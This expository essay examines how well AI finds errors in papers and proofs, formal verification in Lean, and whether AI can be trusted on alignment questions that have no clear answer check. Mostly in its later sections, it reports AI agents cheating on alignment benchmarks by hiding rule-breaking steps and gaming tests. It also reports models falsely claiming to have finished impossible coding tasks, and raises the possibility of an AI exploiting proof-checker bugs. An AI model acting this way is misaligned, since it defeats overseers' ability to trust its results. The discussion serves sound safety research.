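AI models did much worse in an early test with harder errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert an error into each of 713 versions of papers accepted by ICML, another machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out changes that were too easy to spot. Five models then ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain an error.

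GPT-5 did best, with the planted error appearing in its first three passages 19.2% of the time and in its first ten 39.1% of the time. Someone who read all ten passages for each of 100 such papers would find about 39 planted errors in 1,000 passages. Some of the other passages might contain genuine mistakes, since the work of Bianchi and colleagues suggests that accepted papers have several each. Those mistakes could also have pushed planted ones out of the top ten, so the test may underestimate the models.

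Newer models have done better on similar tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when it read the whole paper at once, and 71.6% when it ran inside a system that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. The system helped most with faulty reasoning, where the evidence of a mistake may be several pages away. The errors and scoring differ from those in FLAWS, so the rise from 39% to 72% can't be attributed entirely to better models.

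Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found much the same with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all the errors in a first version of the test, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. A score of 71% therefore depends on how hard the errors were to find. The table shows some of the eleven systems compared.

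| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made | Comments per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | 4 |
| All eleven together | 93 | 3,641 | 39 |

Pooling the systems raises recall a lot but produces about 364 comments per paper before anyone removes duplicates. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments were right, and some surely pointed to faults already in the papers.

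The pooled result also shows the limits of combining similar checkers. Together, the eleven systems missed seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. If they had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. For one of the omissions, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about that to rule out selective reporting.

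Evidence about false alarms is thinner. When people used the system tested by Nguyen and colleagues on papers they chose, they liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, so about 41% of votes were negative. They complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, precision rose from 88.9% to 93.8% but recall fell from 32.3% to 26.6%, so newer models aren't always more thorough.

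On short, self-contained problems, the latest models can catch flaws without rejecting valid work. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models mechanics problems, some with a flaw that made them invalid. In two families of these problems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected nearly all the flawed versions and didn't flag any of the valid ones. In a 40-page paper, a checker has far more chances to miss a mistake or flag something correct.

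### Errors that authors really made

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that researchers make. Jayaram and colleagues tested AI on 29 real errors in the equations and proofs of 26 mathematics and computer science papers, all of which had led to a published correction or a retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors when given a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model but divides the paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7% (26 of 29).

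The best system in an earlier study of such errors found 21.1%, though with a stricter grader. The corrections were already public, so the model could have learned about some of them in training or found them through the tool's web search. The comparison also doesn't include false alarms.

Google also let authors use the tool before they submitted papers to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 35% of the 733 ICML respondents said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix, as did 12% of the 124 STOC respondents. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". However, only 65% of the ICML group and 56% of the STOC group said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The survey received less than one response for every five submissions,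 and authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to reply.

When an author fixes a proof before submitting it, the mistake never enters the literature, and reviewers, who are already hard to recruit, don't have to spend time on it.

### When the human answer is wrong

AI can also reveal mistakes without looking for them, by solving the same problem independently. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from experts, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

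The researchers had originally marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Comparing Astra's answer with an expert's reveals a mistake only when the two differ. If both had made the same mistake, the researchers would have marked the answer correct and had no reason to look again. Some experts had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. An AI's objection can also be wrong, as when Astra, without web access, rejected two problems as impossible to solve.

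In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong. In three tests based on published exercises and exams, 148 of 152 apparent mistakes came from a badly worded question, a wrong reference answer or a faulty grader, and four came from the model. One automated grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

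On another test, written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, partly because the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions. They had mostly checked answers marked wrong, so they would have missed most cases where the model and the reference answer shared an error. Even so, when an AI is graded against human answers, some of its apparent errors are likely to be mistakes in those answers.

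### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger kind of checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in an exact formal language. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks every step.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines an even number as 2 times some whole number. She then takes two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, adds them, and rewrites the sum as 2(*m* + *n*), which is 2 times a whole number. The kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or a theorem it has already checked. If she had written 2(*m* × *n*) by mistake, the kernel would have rejected that step.

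Once the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it, how long it is or how convincing it looks. A proof from an AI that is usually wrong is then as good as one from a famous mathematician. Formal proofs are an ideal case of Ashby's point about testing an answer in parts, because a proof with a million steps needs only a million small checks.

Readers still have to trust the kernel, but it is much smaller than an AI model. In an online discussion among Lean users, van Doorn (2025) put the kernel at roughly 20,000 lines of code, and separate programs that can check the same proofs at 6,000 to 8,000. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the theorem may still be true even though this proof failed. The method also works only for claims that someone can state formally, so Lean could check the calculations in a drug trial but not whether the patients took the drug.

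### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

A recent theorem about quantum computers shows how much this can matter. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data exponentially faster than an ordinary one. They measured speed by how often a computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s.

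Earlier work had shown that after *T* looks, the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the input. Its degree is at most 2*T*, and its value is always between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the average, over all possible inputs, of the squared change in *f* when that bit flips. The fourth bit has an influence of 0.25, the third 0.01, and each of the others 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of this kind varies much at all, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are.

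If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs without needing exponentially more looks.

In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for years. The proof turned out to be wrong. Aaronson had written in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", although he hadn't yet studied it carefully.

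In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof by its AI research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system improved the result twice while working on related problems, and Lean accepted the final version too.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood this proof either, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had worked through and understood it. In 2019 he had only the human authors' word and the look of the paper to go on.

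### What people still have to check

People's most important remaining job is to make sure the formal statement means what its author intended. According to Lean's reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if it does. Suppose the definition of an even number had allowed 2 times any number, including fractions. Every whole number would then count as even; 7, for example, is 2 times 3.5. The kernel would still accept the theorem about sums, but the theorem would be trivial. Ashby's machine had the same weakness when its designer left out a condition.

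Checking what a theorem means is usually far less work than checking its proof. A reader can skip thousands of lines of argument and study only the theorem and the definitions it depends on. But those definitions may depend on many others, and a subtle mistake in any of them could change the theorem's meaning.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. Lean accepted it only because of a fault in the kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after someone reported the fault (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to Lean's release notes (2026), it could have let a malicious program prove anything. A separate checker didn't have this fault, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

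An AI system trying to get a proof accepted might find and exploit such a fault, much as Vaid's agents exploited a faulty test. AI can also help remove these faults. Less than a week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

A proof checker can also certify a proof that nobody understands. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on one of the problems for years, but she found the paper on it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. Mathematicians can rely on a certified theorem without understanding its proof, but they may struggle to explain why the theorem is true or use the proof's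 ideas elsewhere.

People can also misunderstand a correct theorem. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, because the algorithm relies on a repeating pattern that random data almost never contain.

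## Whether greater intelligence corrects itself when answers are hard to check

A proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody understands, but no program can confirm that an ethical theory is true or that a government has the right plan for the next fifty years. The same is true of much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. People who work on these questions get little feedback, or get it too late to use, so a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

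*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. Experts can verify the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but a fuzzy task has no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, since anyone can see whether a photo contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

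Michelson and Morley could run their experiments safely, but the equivalent for alignment would be to give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it did. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker systems, and then have to judge what the results imply about the AI that worries them.

### The reversal test

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the dangers of amplification, but its writer favours amplification and had already given the reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025. One reason is the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose a bias towards keeping things as they are. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something should explain why the present amount is best.

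Applied to intelligence and the risk of human extinction from AI, the test has three steps.

1. Would making people less intelligent reduce the risk? No.
2. Is the present level of intelligence likely to be the safest one? Not very.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

The writer admits that this isn't really a proof. Someone taking the test could answer yes at step 1, because people who weren't clever enough to build advanced AI couldn't be killed by it, but they would at least have to say so.

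*Part 2* contains a reply to step 2. Societies have adapted to the people they have, so their ways of regulating dangerous technology may work best at roughly the present level of intelligence, just as doorways suit people of roughly the present height. But this is mainly an argument against fast change, since institutions might keep up if intelligence rose by a few points per generation.

There's also a gap between steps 2 and 3, because the risk might rise as people become able to build dangerous technology, then fall once they can control it. If people today are in the rising phase, a small increase in intelligence would make things worse and a large one might make them better. The reversal test can't show which phase they are in.

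*Part 1* also argues that very good outcomes take more understanding than very bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Many good outcomes are also "one-shot", meaning that people can't learn by failing. Researchers can try again if they fail to build a powerful AI, but they may get only one chance to make it safe. This makes it more important to work out the answer in advance, and intelligence should help with that.

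This is a good reason to want better thinkers on such problems, but it doesn't guarantee they will know when they have found the answer.

### How much smarter people would have to be

Alchemists worked hard and often sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses them to explain why alignment is so hard. In principle, an alchemist should be able to tell that having a great alchemical insight feels different from knowing enough nuclear physics to change one element into another, but in practice the alchemists couldn't. The page claims that people today are in the same position with alignment, since believing they have a solution isn't strongly correlated with having one.

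The proposed remedy is to make people smarter. People "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might start to notice when they were rationalising, and might eventually stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar subjects.

When few ideas work, a researcher must be very good at rejecting bad ones before her conclusions are reliable. Suppose one in 1,000 of her ideas for solving alignment would work. She recognises 90% of the ideas that would work and mistakenly accepts 1% of the others. When she believes she has a solution, she is right about 8% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, she would have to accept only one bad idea in 10,000, a hundredth of her current rate. If she instead had better ideas, so that one in ten would work, she would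 be right 91% of the time without becoming any more self-critical.

The experiments on ability and bias found that more able people are usually more accurate but about as inclined as others to favour their own side. This is evidence against the idea that self-correction improves steadily with intelligence. But it is indirect evidence about levels of intelligence far above the participants', which nobody has reached, and it can't rule out a sudden improvement there.

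History doesn't suggest the threshold is close. Einstein reached general relativity with very little data, which the page cites as an example of what a genius can do. He then spent about three decades on an unsuccessful unified theory of physics. Isaac Newton was an alchemist for much of his life. Neither example refutes the claim, which is about people beyond this level, but both show how much self-correction the extra step or two would have to add.

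A better test would ask researchers to record how confident they are in their ideas before anyone tries them. If the most able 0.01% were much less overconfident than the most able 1%, especially in fields new to them, the claim would look more plausible. The record would have to include failures, because people remember great scientists for the ideas that worked. Amplified people could take the same test on questions that will be answered within a few years, before anyone relied on their judgement about questions that won't be. Even then, good judgement on the first kind of question might not carry over to the second.

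*Part 1* gives a reason to expect gradual progress. It accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but suggests that this gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete. Few people jump off a roof because they believe they can fly. Understanding can also make an abstract danger feel concrete. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a needle that has just been in an infected person's arm, though the virus is invisible. On this view, smarter AI researchers would see the danger of their work more vividly and find it harder to explain away.

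The needle example works because scientists have established how HIV spreads. When the facts are unsettled, a capable thinker could make an imaginary danger feel as vivid as a real one.

### More capable but not wiser

The argument about the three-year-old with an adult's strength was that amplification might increase people's abilities without increasing their wisdom. *HIA and X-risk part 2* adds reasons why other people might not be able to make up for that lack of wisdom. Other people would find it harder to tell when someone much more intelligent was mistaken, lying or overconfident. The amplified people might get used to being the smartest in the room and stop listening. If they all belonged to one community, they might also check each other less.

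*Part 1* treats some of the same deference as an advantage. If many people who were obviously smarter and better informed than today's AI researchers said that advanced AI was too dangerous to build, those researchers would find it harder to carry on. But the public would defer to these smarter people just as readily if they were wrong.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, pointed out in a comment that almost nobody with an IQ above 145 is working on the risk from AI. He also cited how long people took to write down even very obvious strategic arguments about AI. If strategic competence hardly improves with intelligence, amplifying intelligence wouldn't relieve what he sees as humanity's main shortage.

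Dai first said that about 11 million people have such high IQs. He got the figure from Gemini 3 Pro, which he trusted because the question seemed simple. Another commenter pointed out that the figure seemed to be based on an average IQ of 100 everywhere, though that average comes from the richest and healthiest countries. Later estimates were 6 or 7 million, which makes little difference to the argument.

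A weak link between intelligence and strategic competence could still matter. Suppose the correlation is 0.3. People with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average, would on average be 0.9 standard deviations above average in strategic competence. That is better than about 82% of people, though nearly one person in five would do at least as well. Such a correlation comes from comparing different people, so raising one person's IQ might improve their strategy by more or less than it suggests.

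The essay's writer called Dai's question a good one and was still thinking about it. They expected to conclude that amplification is very valuable, but that it's also important to improve other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to give amplified children a healthy intellectual community. This concedes part of Dai's point, since the benefit would then depend on more than intelligence.

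*Part 1* responds more directly to the worry about wisdom. It argues that judgement, wisdom and persuading a society to adopt better values are all difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with them too, with no obvious upper limit. This is probably right, but a trait can depend partly on intelligence and still lag far behind it.

Wisdom's lag behind intelligence could also go unnoticed. One commenter, using a fantasy game's character scores, worried about mass-producing "tech wizards with wis 10 and int 20" and wanted a wisdom test alongside the IQ test. Without one, it's hard to tell whether a method that raises IQ also raises wisdom. Wisdom does seem easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence, so schools and mentors might provide some of the wisdom that biological methods can't.

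### What gets faster first

Even if amplification sped up every kind of research, it could still increase risk by changing the order in which results arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon use the term "differential intellectual progress" for prioritizing intellectual work that reduces risk over work that increases it. For AI, this means learning how to make advanced systems safe before learning how to build them. A safe system requires both kinds of knowledge, so people who learn only how to build advanced systems could build dangerous ones.

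*Part 2* gives several reasons why alignment might gain less from extra intelligence than research into more powerful AI does.

Researchers who want more powerful AI can run many experiments and see what works. They can combine one new idea with many older ones, and large groups can pursue different projects at once. Alignment researchers mostly can't experiment on the systems that worry them, because those systems don't exist yet. Their insights often rule out possible solutions instead of suggesting new ones, and each researcher has to understand most of the earlier insights before starting. Alignment work may also depend more on patience and the humility to look for flaws in one's own reasoning.

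Suppose amplification triples the speed of any work that depends on raw problem-solving and doesn't change the speed of the rest.

| | Share of the work that triples in speed | Years needed without amplification | Years needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building very powerful AI | 80% | 25 | 11.7 |
| Making it safe | 40% | 20 | 14.7 |

Without amplification, the safety work is ready five years early. With amplification, both projects finish sooner, but the safety work is ready three years too late. Swapping the two percentages, which nobody has measured, would have widened the safety lead instead.

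Amplified people may also arrive too late to help. One commenter on *part 2* guessed that large increases in IQ were about fifty years away, probably later than AI much more intelligent than people. The writer thought that with $200 million to $1 billion, strong genetic methods might be technically possible within five or ten years, though the children would then have to grow up. *If Anyone Builds It* assumes this delay. Its plan is to shut down frontier AI development first, then give many amplified researchers years or decades to work on alignment. This avoids the problem in the table because the researchers don't have to win a race, but the shutdown has to last.

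### Handing the questions to AI

If amplifying people's intelligence would take too long, AI might do the thinking instead, but Dai doubts that it will be ready for the hardest questions when people need it. His interview with Forethought, a research organisation, covered whether the leading AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Developers can train AI on problems whose answers they can check, but they have no such answers for what people ought to value, or for what Dai calls "illegible problems", crucially important problems that hardly anyone has noticed.

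Dai has argued about this with William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-run future. He thinks some of the risks can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. MacAskill also favours slowing down, but he thinks the first months matter most. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, MacAskill expects more benefit from stretching that period from six months to a year than from ten years to twenty. He also wants people to prepare AI systems to work on the hard questions as early as possible, and to make sure leaders listen to the results.

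Dai replied that several problems may all have to be solved, which changes the value of extra time. He suggested comparing the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) with its fourth power. If *f*(*x*) is the chance of solving one problem given a pause of *x* years, the fourth power is the chance of solving four such independent problems.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
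|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the decade before. With four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The numbers are illustrative, and the effect would be weaker if a society that could solve one problem could usually solve the others. Dai also expects later years to be worth more because amplified people might reach adulthood during the pause.

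He objected to giving the questions to AI because people can assess progress in philosophy only with their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI to satisfy that judgement than to make real progress. He noted that developers who use one AI to grade another during training seem to run into this problem constantly. Leaders who listened to the AI might then get answers that are persuasive but wrong. Different systems might also give different people different answers.

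Another participant in the discussion suggested that they might hold the opposite view, that an AI that matches the best human philosophers on familiar questions has no special reason to do worse than humans on new ones. The participant added that the decisions will be made by busy political leaders, who aren't the best human philosophers either. The point about political leaders is fair, but the argument assumes that someone has already established that the AI is as good as the best philosophers, which Dai thinks nobody knows how to do.

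If a pause proved impossible, Dai would want AI that was good at strategy, and might start by asking it what questions he should be asking. He also suggested that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That also means they wouldn't have experiments to catch their mistakes.

### Alignment problems that come with a score

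Alignment research includes some problems with clear measures of success, and AI already does well on those. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

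Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. Each agent read the existing research and its colleagues' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. An AI monitor read the code to make sure that the method followed the rules, which banned training on test questions or on the output of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
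4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and posted the score for all the agents to see.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, the method scored 50%, because it closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on an easy test and ignoring the others.

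The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent that had merely learned to satisfy the original tests should have failed the new one. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the results didn't carry over.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose their own methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. Picking the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If all 150 methods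 were equally good and luck moved each score by about 3 points, the best would still look about 8 points better than it was.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Good judgement about where to begin may not matter much when an agent can try something and see a score half an hour later.

Even here, monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but they could not exclude cheating they didn't detect.

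### When there is no score

People chose the ten problems and the tests, which is the part of the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps establish that the next is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the research. They argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it, because the AI could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment.

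Part of their argument is that because developers train AI on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some may also be unlike the mistakes people make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the AI under test that it was being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

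Current systems already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests using impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Those failures are fairly easy to catch because someone can run the code.

Errors can also come from combining the evidence. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, and a dangerous AI would pass each one 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, it would pass all ten about once in ten million tries. But suppose there's a 5% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that lets any AI pass. The dangerous AI would then pass all ten at least 5% of the time, even though every individual test report could still be accurate. Shared assumptions are more likely when copies of one AI do the research, because they have the same training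 and blind spots.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on tasks they can't, or they could break hard questions into parts that people can check. Ashby also proposed testing an answer in parts, but this works less well here because someone still has to decide how the errors in the parts are related.

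### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to do is a task without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models do it by comparing their choices with those of ten AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each with a clear favourite, meaning one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart.

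The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher, agreed with the choice about 77% of the time. To get that figure, Baig and colleagues often had to compare one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. In the 50 pairs where a single person had scored both, agreement was 83%.

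With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way. The paper's chart shows 19 models, and if all of them had guessed at random, there would be a fair chance that one reached 60%. Fable 5's result probably isn't all luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. But no other model's score was clearly different from guessing, not even those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at other work.

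Some of the gap may be easy to close. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A model that guessed should have got about half of them right. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

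Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time when judgements at every confidence level were counted, so one expert's preference between an ordinary pair of proposals was almost no guide to another's. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgements were counted, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also limited the test to pairs with a clear favourite. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither they nor the models had had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

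Experts can also agree and be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the scientific literature up to 2025. They could identify the topics and methods that people later used, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they probably weren't brilliant ideas that people had missed, although the experts may have failed to recognize some good ones.

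The proposed experiments would settle some of these disagreements, but nobody can yet test whether a plan for aligning a far more capable AI works.
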